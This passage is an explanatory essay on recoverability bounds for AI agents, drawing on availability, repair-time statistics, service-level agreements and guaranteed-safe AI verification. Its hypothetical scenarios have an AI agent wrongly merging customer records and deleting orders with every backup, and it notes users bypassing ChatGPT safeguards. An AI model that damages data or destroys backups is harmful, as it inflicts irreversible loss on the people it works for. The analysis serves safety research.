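# Availability, repair times and recovery objectives as precedents for AI recoverability bounds

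## Recovery guarantees in engineering and the AI bound they might inform

A recovery guarantee is a promise that a failed system will return to working order within a stated time. Engineers have made such guarantees for decades about military electronics, telephone exchanges and computer centres, expressing them through availability (the share of time a system is working), repair-time statistics, and the recovery objectives in organisations' contingency plans. Some proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees need a similar promise that, if an AI system does harm, people or machines can bring the world back to an acceptable state by a stated deadline, with a stated probability. How much of the engineers' practice applies to AI is an open question, because most of it was developed for equipment that breaks in familiar ways, whereas an AI agent can fail by competently doing the wrong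 thing.

A hypothetical firm lets an AI agent operate its order database. Serious faults occur every 1,000 hours on average, or roughly every six weeks, and recovery takes one hour on average. The firm's managers aren't satisfied with averages and require that the database be restored within 4 hours of a serious fault with probability at least 0.99.

### One failure from onset to return

Suppose that at 14:00 the agent misreads an instruction about duplicate accounts and starts merging different customers' records, while the database keeps running.

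| Time | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13:45 | Before the fault | The firm makes its last clean copy of the database |
| 14:00 | Onset | The agent merges the first wrong pair of records |
| 14:25 | Detection | A clerk notices a stranger's name on an order, and staff stop the agent |
| 14:35 | Diagnosis | An engineer traces the damage to the merge job |
| 14:50 | Repair | The engineer finishes restoring the copy from 13:45 |
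| 14:58 | Check | Staff finish comparing the restored orders with the payment records |
| 15:00 | Return to service | The firm reopens the database |

The recovery time is the full hour from 14:00 to 15:00, including the 25 minutes when nobody knew that anything was wrong. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average of such intervals over many failures, but definitions of the interval vary. Some maintenance contracts count only from the start of the repair itself and leave out the wait for parts, which would make the repair time above 25 minutes, from 14:35 to 15:00. Designers of fault-tolerant systems usually also count the time before anyone notices the failure. If parts and technicians take another six days to arrive, a contract for a mean repair time of 24 hours is no better for the customer than one for a mean recovery time of seven days.

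The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average period of normal work between a return to service, here at 15:00, and the next failure. The firm's MTTF is 1,000 hours, which with the one-hour MTTR gives an availability of about 99.9%.

The recovery time objective (RTO) and the recovery point objective (RPO) are limits that somebody chooses. With an RTO of 4 hours, the firm has until 18:00 if it starts the clock at the onset, or until 18:25 if it starts the clock when staff stop the agent. The RPO is measured backwards from the disruption and limits how much recent work the restore may lose. Here the firm loses 40 minutes of work, despite an RPO of 30 minutes and a clean copy that was only 15 minutes old at the onset. Customers went on ordering until 14:25, and the restore wipes out their genuine orders along with the bad merges.

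Military buyers and telephone companies developed availability and repair-time statistics for equipment they owned in quantity and repaired often, so their averages were based on many failures. RTO and RPO belong to a kind of planning that began in computer centres in the mid to late 1970s, when managers started preparing for the loss of a mainframe. They could load backup tapes onto a machine at another site, and because most work then ran in batches, they could tolerate some delay.

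The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a contingency guide in 2002, and NIST (2010) announced its replacement. The new edition, *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, requires a plan for every federal information system and sets out seven steps. The first steps are a policy statement and an analysis of how an outage would affect the organisation, and the last are exercises and upkeep of the plan. Planners may never see the disaster they plan for, so they rely on rehearsals and have few or no real failures to average.

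### Guaranteed-safe AI

The AI work is much more recent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of approaches that aim for quantitative evidence of safety and described their common structure. It criticizes reliance on testing because testers can miss failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building the evidence from three parts.

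A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions change its surroundings. For the order database, it would cover the tables, the backup schedule, the restore tool and the staff on call. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues state in their definition that this evidence holds relative to the world model.

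In their formal version, a policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The world model returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given a defensible probability. For example, nobody knows how likely the engineer on call is to answer her phone at 3 a.m., so the model can list several ways she might behave, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

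Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), with ordinary test suites near the bottom. They say strong guarantees need at least level 8, where a finite amount of checking leaves a known amount unchecked.

Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI system able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions about the world, but less openly. The first answer supports only the existence of an accurate model, while auditors need one they can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World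 Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, says that existing methods for building controllers that are correct by design are impractical in open-ended settings because they need explicit, finite models and an exhaustive search of them. The order database is fairly easy to model because people built its tables and backups and can describe them exactly, but the parcels that leave the warehouse are harder to model.

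Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that operators monitor a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, and disable the system if they find any. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot safely be switched off at once, so Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a trustworthy backup that takes the system to a safe state. They give neither a deadline nor a probability for that transition, and a recoverability bound would supply both.

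Work on the idea has changed direction since 2024. Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" of verified checks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explained that frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the programme had planned to fund would now probably arrive by default. ARIA cancelled the £18m strand meant to fund them.

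In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, his successor as director, Ammann, judged timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely. She emphasised open-source tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application and the end of 2027 as the closing date. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22m, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems. Ammann still describes a possible later use in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller have a certificate covering their combined behaviour. A recovery guarantee would apply to that arrangement, but most of the programme's current money is going elsewhere.

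The wider field is not close to it either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on the formal verification of agents built on language models, found that only run-time monitoring had been demonstrated in production, and that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. A recovery that takes hours and involves several people goes well beyond that range.

### The recoverability bound

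A recoverability bound is a claim that, after a failure, an acceptable state is reached within a stated time with at least a stated probability. As a formula:

P(recovery time ≤ T | failure) ≥ p

The upright bar means "given". Whoever writes such a bound must choose what counts as a failure, what counts as an acceptable state, the time T and the probability p. A lenient choice of any of these makes the bound easy to meet. If the firm counts only crashes as failures, the bound doesn't cover the merged customer records. If "acceptable" means that the database answers queries, the firm was still in an acceptable state at 14:20, while the agent was merging its customers' records. If it means that orders and payments match, the firm reached an acceptable state at about 15:00. If it also means that no customer has received a stranger's parcel, restoring the database may not be enough.

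For the firm, T is 4 hours from the onset and p is 0.99. At about nine serious faults a year, that allows one late recovery in roughly eleven years. The mean recovery time of one hour is not enough to determine whether the firm meets the bound, because that depends on how widely individual recovery times vary.

Because the bound applies only "given a failure", it doesn't limit how often failures occur. An agent that broke the database every ten hours could satisfy it, and the firm would then suffer a late recovery about every six weeks. The bound also doesn't limit how late a recovery may be, so a recovery that takes five hours counts the same as one that never happens.

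The bound fits easily into the formal scheme of guaranteed-safe AI. Let ψ(π, m) be the probability, under policy π and world model m, that recovery takes at most 4 hours given a failure, and let the permitted range run from 0.99 to 1. If the model returns a set of distributions, the lowest probability across the set must be at least 0.99. Dalrymple and colleagues also require every specification to be one that a system can, in principle, satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimising. A recovery deadline meets this requirement.

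### Targets, predictions, records and proofs

Several sentences can use the figure of 4 hours and look alike, yet have very different support. "The database must be back within 4 hours" states a target, as an RTO does. Missing the target doesn't refute it, and managers can adopt it even if the firm has no backups.

An engineer might add up the likely times for detection, diagnosis and restoration, and predict that 99% of recoveries will finish within 4 hours. This prediction is only as reliable as her estimates of those times. For a fault like the merged records, she may have no data on how long the damage goes unnoticed.

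"Last year the firm had nine serious faults and recovered from each within 4 hours" is a measured record. Even if the logs are accurate, it is weaker evidence of reliability than managers may think, because a firm that met the deadline only 95% of the time would still have about a 63% chance of nine successes in nine. Records also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. Its record may not predict future safety if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Similarly, the firm's record becomes much less useful as evidence once the firm replaces the agent with a newer model.

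A proved bound follows mathematically from a world model and a specification. Proofs take a lot of work. Ammann, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, puts the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, though she expects AI to reduce that effort. She adds that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system was built right, from validation, which is checking that it was the right system to build. A proof can settle the firm's verification question within the world model, but whether "orders and payments agree" is the right test of recovery is a question of validation.

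Errors in the world model also weaken the bound, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the confidence that a property proved over n steps holds in the real world is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the firm had a proof that recovery within 4 hours was certain according to the model, and the model covered that time in 240 one-minute steps. To keep confidence at 0.99, the firm could tolerate a chance of model error of about one in 24,000 per minute. If the proof itself gave only 0.99, the firm could tolerate no model error.

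## Availability targets and what they leave unsaid

Database suppliers advertise availability figures of about 99.9%, like the firm's. Such a figure is a weaker promise of recovery than it sounds, because it averages over a long series of failures and repairs, and a system with a good average can still have a very long outage.

### Where the percentage comes from

Suppose the database works for X₁ hours, is down for Y₁ hours, works for X₂ hours, is down for Y₂ hours, and so on. After n such cycles, the share of time it has spent working is

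(X₁ + … + Xₙ) / (X₁ + … + Xₙ + Y₁ + … + Yₙ)

Dividing the top and bottom by n turns each sum into an average. As n grows, the average working period settles at the MTTF and the average recovery at the MTTR, so the share settles at

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

For the firm this ratio, which engineers call steady-state availability, is 1,000/1,001, or 99.90%. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, derives the same ratio from the renewal-reward theorem, a general result about processes that repeatedly start afresh. Both averages must be finite, but the formula depends on the recovery times only through their mean. Availability is therefore the same whether every recovery takes an hour or recoveries range from a minute to two days with a mean of an hour.

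Some texts write the formula with MTBF, the mean time between failures, but define it differently. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) defines it as MTTF + MTTR, the time from one failure to the next. *Reliability and fault tolerance in the European ADS project* (2013), which concerns accelerator-driven nuclear reactors, uses it in place of MTTF in the formula above. In that formula, the choice of definition changes the firm's calculated availability by only about one part in a million, but a machine that works for 100 hours and then needs 100 hours of repair comes out at either 50% or 67%.

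### An instant, a month and the long run

Availability can also mean the probability that a system is working at one particular moment, which *Formal Availability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2016) calls instantaneous or point availability. If failures strike at a constant rate λ = 1/MTTF and repairs finish at a constant rate μ = 1/MTTR, a system that starts in working order has

A(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−(λ + μ)t)

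At time zero this equals 1. As t grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving the steady-state formula, μ/(λ + μ). With the firm's numbers, A(t) comes within a thousandth of a percentage point of 99.90% after five hours.

Real systems take longer to settle because their failure rates are not constant at first. *Reliability and Availability in Virtualized Networks* (2025), a survey, describes an early period in which mistakes in design, deployment and configuration cause most failures. The European ADS paper warns engineers to use the steady-state formula cautiously until that period is over. A firm that replaces its agent with a newer model every few months might never leave this early period.

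Contracts and managers usually use availability over a set interval, such as the share of a month that a system spends working, and this depends partly on luck. In a 30-day month, the firm has about a 49% chance of no serious fault, and so of 100% availability. If every recovery took exactly an hour, a month with one fault would have 99.86% availability. The firm would therefore miss a monthly target of 99.9% about half the time, even though its long-run availability is 99.90%.

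Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system runs for a whole interval without a failure. A system with frequent but very short outages can have high availability and poor reliability. The order database has about an 85% chance of running for a week without a serious fault.

### Which hours count

Inherent availability counts only repair work as downtime, assuming that staff, tools and spare parts are always on hand. Operational availability also counts logistics, administrative delays and planned maintenance. If repair and checking typically took 25 minutes, as they did after the merged records, the database would have an inherent availability of 99.96% and an operational availability of 99.90%.

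The gap between inherent and operational availability can be much wider. With a 24-hour repair and a six-day wait, equipment that fails every 1,000 hours has an inherent availability of 97.7% and an operational availability of 85.6%. Suppliers can control the inherent figure through their designs, so it is reasonable to hold them to it. A recoverability bound needs the operational figure, with downtime counted from the onset of the failure. If the firm logged each failure as starting when a clerk noticed it, the measured availability would rise to 99.94% without any improvement in the database.

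### Counting nines

Engineers describe availability targets by their number of nines, so 99.99% is "four nines". The allowances below use the same arithmetic as Google's *Availability Table*, which assumes no planned downtime. The last two columns show two ways for the firm to reach each level.

| Availability | Downtime per year | Downtime per 30 days | Mean recovery time needed, with a failure every 1,000 hours | MTTF needed, with one-hour recoveries |
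|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 1 hour | 1,000 hours (six weeks) |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 6 minutes | 10,000 hours (14 months) |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes | 26 seconds | 36 seconds | 100,000 hours (11 years) |

If detection always took 25 minutes, as it did with the merged records, the firm could not reach 99.99% by speeding up repairs alone. In *Nines are Not Enough*, Google engineers Mogul and Wilkes (2019) call it "an astounding feat of engineering" for a large cloud service to go from 99.99% to 99.999% and sustain that over a long time.

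The same availability percentage can describe very different failures. A database that is down for one hour after every 1,000 hours of work has an availability of 99.90%, and so does one that is down for 100 hours after every 100,000. If those durations never varied, the first database would always meet the firm's 4-hour limit. The second would fail only about once in eleven years, but each outage would last four days and miss the limit. The agent that breaks the database every ten hours satisfies the recoverability bound, even though the database's availability is only 91%.

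In a 2011 outage, Amazon took far longer to restore service to some users than its promised uptime percentage allowed. The contract for its EC2 computing service promised 99.95% uptime over a year, which allows about 4.4 hours of downtime. According to The Register's *Amazon fine print limits potential credits for cloud outage* (2011), some users were affected for as long as four days, if not more. Four days is about 22 times the yearly allowance.

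### When some failures are permanent

The steady-state formula also assumes that every failure ends in a repair. Suppose instead that 2% of the firm's serious faults are permanent, because the agent deletes the orders along with every backup and nobody can reconstruct them. The other 98% still take an hour to repair on average.

Each fault has one chance in 50 of being the last, so the firm can expect permanent loss after about 50 faults. Fifty working periods of 1,000 hours and 49 one-hour repairs add up to 50,049 hours, or about 5.7 years. After that the database is down for good, and the share of time it has spent working falls towards zero. Its long-run availability is therefore zero, however quickly the engineers make ordinary repairs.

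The firm would get little warning from its records. Permanent faults occur at an average rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. If that rate is constant, the chance of a year (8,760 hours) without one is e^(−0.175), or about 84%. In such a year, the firm will typically have eight or nine ordinary faults, each lasting about an hour, and record availability near 99.9%. An auditor couldn't distinguish that record from the record of a database with only repairable faults. About 42% of such systems would go five years without a permanent fault, and 17% would go ten.

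The firm can make this worse by calculating its MTTR from completed repairs. The permanent fault is never repaired, so it never enters the average, and the formula still gives 99.9% availability even though the database no longer exists.

One remedy is to keep the two kinds of failure apart, as *MMAPs to model complex multi-state systems with vacation policies* (2025) does by calculating separate rates for repairable and non-repairable failures. For the firm these are 0.98 and 0.02 per 1,000 hours. After the first few hours, the probability that the database is working at time t is then approximately

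A(t) ≈ 0.999 × e^(−0.00002t)

where 0.999 reflects the ordinary repairs and the other factor is the chance that no permanent fault has occurred yet.

Modellers who want a steady-state answer from a model with an absorbing state, which the system never leaves, can add an artificial return from that state. *Correcting for Non-Markovian Asymptotic Effects using Markovian Representation* (2017) discusses this technique for a system with two redundant parts. The technique is harmless there because the quantity of interest, the long-run hazard rate, doesn't depend on how fast the artificial return is.

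Availability does depend on the repair time assigned to the firm's permanent faults. If an engineer pretends that these faults take 100 hours to repair, overall MTTR is 2.98 hours and availability is 99.7%. If she pretends they take 10,000 hours, availability is 83%. Nobody can repair these faults, so neither availability figure describes the database.

### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers use the term "error budget" for the amount of failure an availability target allows. A target of 99.9% leaves a budget of 0.1%. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, explains that the budget settles a conflict between developers, who want to release features quickly, and reliability engineers, who would rather change less. Product managers set the target, a monitoring system measures performance, and developers may release new versions while some of the budget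 remains. If a service must answer 99.999% of its queries in a quarter, a problem that makes 0.0002% of them fail uses a fifth of the budget.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives sample rules for an online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must formally review its causes.

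A 99.9% target would allow the firm 40 minutes of downtime in four weeks, so a single one-hour recovery would trigger both rules. The firm could then refuse the agent new versions or wider permissions until enough time had passed. Thurgood says changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, which makes a freeze on changes an obvious response. A freeze would be less effective against the agent, which writes to the database all day without needing a new release, so the firm would also have to restrict what the agent may write.

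Google treats its availability targets as both a minimum and a maximum, because it regards reliability far above the target as a waste of money and development time. That approach is sensible for a video site whose users can reload the page, but it is a poor way to manage irreversible harms.

### Measuring what users experience

How useful a budget is depends on how availability is measured. Google's worldwide services are almost never completely up or down, so *Embracing Risk* measures their availability by the share of requests that succeed. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% can fail up to 250 requests a day and still meet it.

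This success ratio has its own biases, according to *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020). In one large group of users of Google's office software, 1% of the active users produced 62% of the events, so the ratio mostly reflected their experience. During an outage, some people give up, which makes the outage look smaller, while some programs retry repeatedly, which makes it look larger.

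Hauer and colleagues propose a measure called user-uptime, which treats each user's requests as tests of the service. After a successful request, the time until that user's next request counts as uptime, and after a failed request it counts as downtime. They ignore any gap longer than a cutoff, which is 30 minutes for Gmail. User-uptime is the total uptime of all users divided by their total uptime and downtime combined. In simulations of a 15-minute outage within an hour, user-uptime stayed close to the true value of 75%, even when users retried failed requests. The success ratio varied more, and was too low when users retried.

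To separate long outages from short ones, they also calculate availability over every possible window of time. For each window length, from a minute to a month or a quarter, they report the worst window of that length. Google Drive and Google Hangouts both had an availability of 99.972% in one month. The windows showed that Hangouts had suffered one bad episode of about four hours, while Drive had suffered a steady run of short ones. (Google keeps the true levels secret, so the published figures are rescaled, but the shapes of the curves are real.)

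Measuring availability over windows would also make late recoveries easy for the firm to find, because any total outage longer than 4 hours contains a 4-hour window with zero availability. But the method reports only the worst window, so the firm couldn't use it to work out what proportion of its recoveries were late.

Giving every user equal weight is fair when the harm is lost working time, but it can make serious damage look small. If the agent's merges affect 3% of customers each time, and the firm counts the database as 97% available until it is restored, its availability rises from 99.90% to 99.997%, even though a stranger may now have those customers' addresses.

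A bigger problem is that all these measures drop only when requests visibly fail. The database went on accepting orders while the agent merged the records, so the success ratio and user-uptime would both have been perfect. *Embracing Risk* considers a similar case, in which a contacts application shows one user's private contacts to another. Google advises taking the whole service down, if necessary, while engineers find the bug and clean up. This is right, but it lowers measured availability. If the firm's managers rewarded staff only for uptime, staff would have a reason to keep a corrupted database online.

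Mogul and Wilkes criticize the nines more generally for treating all outages of equal length as equally bad, although an hour's outage on Black Friday costs a shop far more than one on an ordinary day in March. They add that customers shouldn't rely on a supplier to report its own performance, and that checking it is especially hard for stored data, where a loss may go unnoticed for years or decades. Their short position paper draws on experience at Google and presents no measurements of its own, but Hauer and colleagues' data support their criticism of averages.

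### What a missed target costs the supplier

A service-level agreement is a contract that attaches consequences, usually financial, to a service target. Suppose the firm rents its database from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and pays for a standby copy in a separate location. The *Amazon RDS Service Level Agreement*, last updated in January 2024, commits AWS to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep such a database available for 99.95% of each month. If availability falls below that level, the firm can claim a credit against that month's charges for the database.

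| Monthly uptime | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% up to 99.95% | more than 21.6 minutes, up to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% up to 99.0% | more than 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours | 25% |
| below 95.0% | more than 36 hours | 100% |

If the firm pays $1,000 a month, it gets a $100 credit for a 4-hour outage and a $1,000 credit for a 100-hour outage. For a permanent loss, it would get no more than $1,000 for the month, whatever the orders were worth. The credit normally reduces future bills for the same service, so a firm that leaves may get nothing. To get any credit, the firm must submit a claim, with logs that document the errors, by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. Unless the firm's main agreement provides otherwise, the credit is the only compensation.

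The firm would receive no credit for the merged records. AWS counts a minute as unavailable only if every attempt to connect fails, and the database accepted connections until the firm's staff closed it. The contract also excludes problems caused by the customer's voluntary actions or software, and the agent is the customer's software.

A service credit is therefore a price for poor service. If better equipment would cost AWS more than the credits it would save, the contract alone gives AWS no reason to buy it. *Embracing Risk* includes a similar calculation for a hypothetical service with $1 million in revenue. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would be worth $900, so Google would not spend more than that on the improvement. This method works when money can make up for the failure.

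Mogul and Wilkes point out that a contract also signals confidence, since the supplier risks its own money on meeting the target. But under the RDS contract the supplier risks at most one month's charges for the affected database, and it loses less when customers forget to claim. The target is also a poor prediction of ordinary performance. Mogul and Wilkes say suppliers often set contractual targets far from the results they expect, and keep stricter ones for internal use.

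AWS offers higher targets of 99.99% for computing spread over several locations (*Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*) and up to 99.999% for a database (*Amazon Aurora DSQL Service Level Agreement*). In both agreements, AWS commits only to commercially reasonable efforts to meet the target.

A guarantee that Microsoft offered in 2019 comes closer to a recoverability bound because it concerns the length of a single recovery. Microsoft's *Understanding and leveraging Azure SQL Database SLA* describes a recovery time objective of 30 seconds and a recovery point objective of 5 seconds for databases copied between two regions. The guarantee doesn't include a probability that the recovery will succeed.

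### A time budget for an AI agent

Long-run availability is no use for an AI bound once permanent loss is possible. If each fault carries a chance of permanent loss, however small, and that chance never shrinks, long-run availability is zero. An agent that will probably destroy the database within six years then gets the same score as one that would take a million years.

An error budget can apply to AI recoverability if it limits the total time outside acceptable states in a fixed period. For the firm, the limit could be 8.76 hours a year. This would rule out the agent that breaks the database every ten hours, because the database would be down for about 800 hours a year.

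The budget would need two changes from ordinary practice. First, the firm would have to count all the time when orders and payments disagreed, even if the database was answering every query. Second, it would have to apply the limit to the expected time outside acceptable states across every future in the world model, including futures that end in permanent loss. If 2% of faults are permanent, average availability over the first year is about 91.6%, or about 730 hours outside acceptable states. That is more than 80 times the budget, even though 84% of firms in this position would finish the year with a total close to the budget.

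The firm would still need a separate limit on permanent loss, because a loss late in the year uses little of a yearly budget. If the agent destroys the database at 23:00 on 31 December, the loss uses only one hour of that year's budget.

The recoverability bound doesn't fill this gap. The agent with 2% permanent faults would fail it, since at most 98% of failures could end in recovery within 4 hours. But an agent with 1% permanent faults could still meet the bound if every other recovery was on time, and it would destroy the database after about eleven years on average. If the firm accepted a 0.1% chance of permanent loss per year, no more than about one fault in 8,800 could be permanent, given nearly nine serious faults a year.

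## Repair times: the mean, the percentiles and the tail

The firm could meet its 4-hour bound easily or miss it badly with the same one-hour mean recovery time, and so the same 99.9% availability.

### What a mean guarantees by itself

Suppose more than a quarter of the firm's recoveries took longer than 4 hours. Those recoveries alone would push the average above one hour, and the others couldn't pull it back down, because no recovery takes less than zero time. With a one-hour mean, then, at most a quarter of recoveries can exceed 4 hours. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative:

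P(recovery time ≥ t) ≤ MTTR / t

The mean alone can't support a stronger guarantee. If three-quarters of recoveries were instantaneous and the rest took slightly over 4 hours, the mean would still be almost exactly one hour. For Markov's inequality to guarantee that 99% of recoveries finish within 4 hours, the mean would have to be 2.4 minutes or less, but the firm's staff took 25 minutes just to notice the merged records.

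It helps to know how much recovery times vary. If their standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) is s, a related result called Cantelli's inequality gives

P(recovery time ≥ MTTR + k) ≤ s² / (s² + k²)

Here k is 3 hours. A standard deviation of 18 minutes would guarantee the firm's bound for any distribution of repair times, but a standard deviation of one hour would guarantee only that at least 90% of them fall within the limit. The standard deviation of incident durations is often larger than their mean, so engineers who want more precise figures usually assume a particular distribution.

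### Exponential and lognormal times

The simplest assumption is that repairs finish at a constant rate, as in the formula for availability at a given moment. Recovery times then follow an exponential distribution:

P(recovery time ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t/MTTR)

With a one-hour mean, 98.2% of recoveries finish within 4 hours, so the firm narrowly misses its bound. Assuming that repair times are exponentially distributed makes the mathematics easy, but it is an odd description of repair work. It implies that an engineer who has been struggling for three hours is as likely to finish in the next ten minutes as one who has just started.

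Engineers more often model repair times as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, as ReliaSoft's *The Lognormal Distribution* explains. The usual argument is that difficulties multiply the repair time. An engineer who doesn't know the system may take twice as long over every step, and missing logs may double the time again. Multiplying these factors adds their logarithms, and a sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution.

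Two numbers fix a lognormal curve: the median M, which half the recoveries beat, and the standard deviation σ of the logarithms, or log-standard deviation. The mean and the percentiles follow from them:

mean = M × e^(σ²/2)

percentile = M × e^(zσ)

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of recoveries finish. The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution and is 1.645 for the 95th percentile, 2.326 for the 99th and 3.090 for the 99.9th. The systems below all have a mean repair time of one hour and 99.9% availability.

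| Recovery times | Median | Finished within 4 hours | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 42 minutes | 98.2% | 4.6 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 53 minutes | 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.0 | 36 minutes | 97.0% | 6.2 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 19 minutes | 95.3% | 10.6 hours | 33.5 hours |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.0 | 8 minutes | 95.5% | 14.2 hours | 65.4 hours |

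A log-standard deviation of 1.5 means that about two-thirds of recoveries lie within a factor of 4.5 of the median. That spread is wide but plausible. *When the Clock Starts Ticking*, an analysis of simulated business disruptions, assumes 1.5 for cyber incidents, citing a median of about 18 hours and a 95th percentile of about 240 hours. Under its assumptions, only about 55% of these recoveries would meet its 24-hour target.

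With σ at 1.5, the firm would have a late recovery about every two and a half years, while its bound allows one every eleven years. Late recoveries would last about nine hours on average. They would make up less than 5% of recoveries but cause 43% of the downtime, compared with 9% if the times were exponentially distributed.

The share of recoveries finished within 4 hours eventually stops falling as σ grows, because a system with very long recoveries must also have many very short ones to keep its mean at one hour. The share never drops below 95.2% if recovery times are lognormal. Without that assumption, Markov's inequality guarantees only 75%.

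The firm meets its bound only if σ is below about 0.7. Its engineers have to shorten the slow repairs relative to typical ones, for example by keeping a second person on call or rehearsing difficult restores, because speeding up typical repairs alone is not enough.

### Requirements that name a percentile

Equipment buyers dealt with this problem by specifying more than a mean. A maintainability requirement, which limits how long repairs may take, commonly pairs a mean repair time with a "maximum" at a stated percentile, often the 90th or 95th. The name is misleading, since one repair in twenty may exceed a maximum set at the 95th percentile.

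Reliability Analytics, a site with calculators for reliability engineers, marks the mean, median and maximum as points on a single curve, which gives the probability of completing a repair within any given time. It assumes lognormal repair times, and it also offers to estimate the maximum from a known MTTR. The calculation needs a value for σ:

maximum = MTTR × e^(zσ − σ²/2)

If the mean repair time is one hour and σ is 1.5, the maximum at the 95th percentile is 3.8 hours. A supplier could therefore truthfully promise the firm "a mean of one hour and a maximum of 4 hours at the 95th percentile" and deliver a system whose repairs run late nearly five times as often as the firm's bound permits.

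If repair times are lognormal with a one-hour mean, their 95th percentile can't exceed 3.9 hours at any value of σ, so promising a 4-hour limit at that percentile adds nothing to promising the mean. Their 99th percentile can be as high as 15 hours, so a 4-hour limit there would add a constraint.

### Measured repair times

The best-known measurements come from supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which recorded about 23,000 failures on more than 20 systems over nine years. In *A large scale study of failures*, Schroeder and Gibson analysed those records together with a year of data from another large machine and found that a lognormal curve described repair times well. Mean repair time ranged from less than an hour on some systems to more than a day on others, so a laboratory-wide average would have been a poor estimate for any one system.

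With 23,000 failures, about 230 repairs lie beyond the 99th percentile and 23 beyond the 99.9th, which is enough to compare a fitted curve with observed slow repairs. Few operators of online services have nearly that many records. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report published by Google, Davidovič (2021) examined incident durations at three unnamed companies. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the sample sizes as 798 incidents at Company A, 350 at Company B and 2,186 at Company C. In 2019 alone the counts were 173, 103 and 609.

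The durations looked roughly lognormal. In a later analysis, *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff takes Company B's median of 67 minutes and 95th percentile of 528 minutes from Davidovič's report and fits a curve with a log-standard deviation of about 1.24. The fit also uses a 5th percentile that Benninghoff had to find by trial and error. On that curve, the mean is roughly two and a half hours, more than twice the median, and about 84% of incidents end within 4 hours.

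Nash works on the VOID, a public database of software incident reports. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, it held over 1,800 reports from close to 600 organisations when Nash and her colleagues reached their early findings. Organisations had resolved 53% of the reported incidents within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell, and the rest formed a long tail. In a later VOID report, durations looked lognormal at some organisations but not others. Benninghoff suspects that the exceptions mix different kinds of incident, but says there is too little context to know.

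Published durations also depend on judgement. In her talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) pointed out that somebody has to decide when an incident began and ended, and that organisations don't all decide in the same way. One company's quarterly average looked terrible because a routine update to its logs had taken 116 hours. Across about 7,000 incidents on public status pages, she found no meaningful correlation between duration and severity. The firm therefore can't use a count of late recoveries as a measure of harm.

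### Whether MTTR reveals an improvement

MTTR began in manufacturing, where, according to Dark Reading, simple devices wore out predictably and took fairly consistent times to repair. Software teams adopted it to judge whether they were getting better at handling incidents. Davidovič tested whether MTTR works for this purpose by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an imaginary experiment many times with random draws.

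1. He started with the durations of a company's real incidents.
2. He split them at random into two groups. Benninghoff puts the group sizes at about 50 to 300, which is what halving the 2019 counts would give.
3. He shortened every incident in one group by 10%, so that this group had a real improvement by construction.
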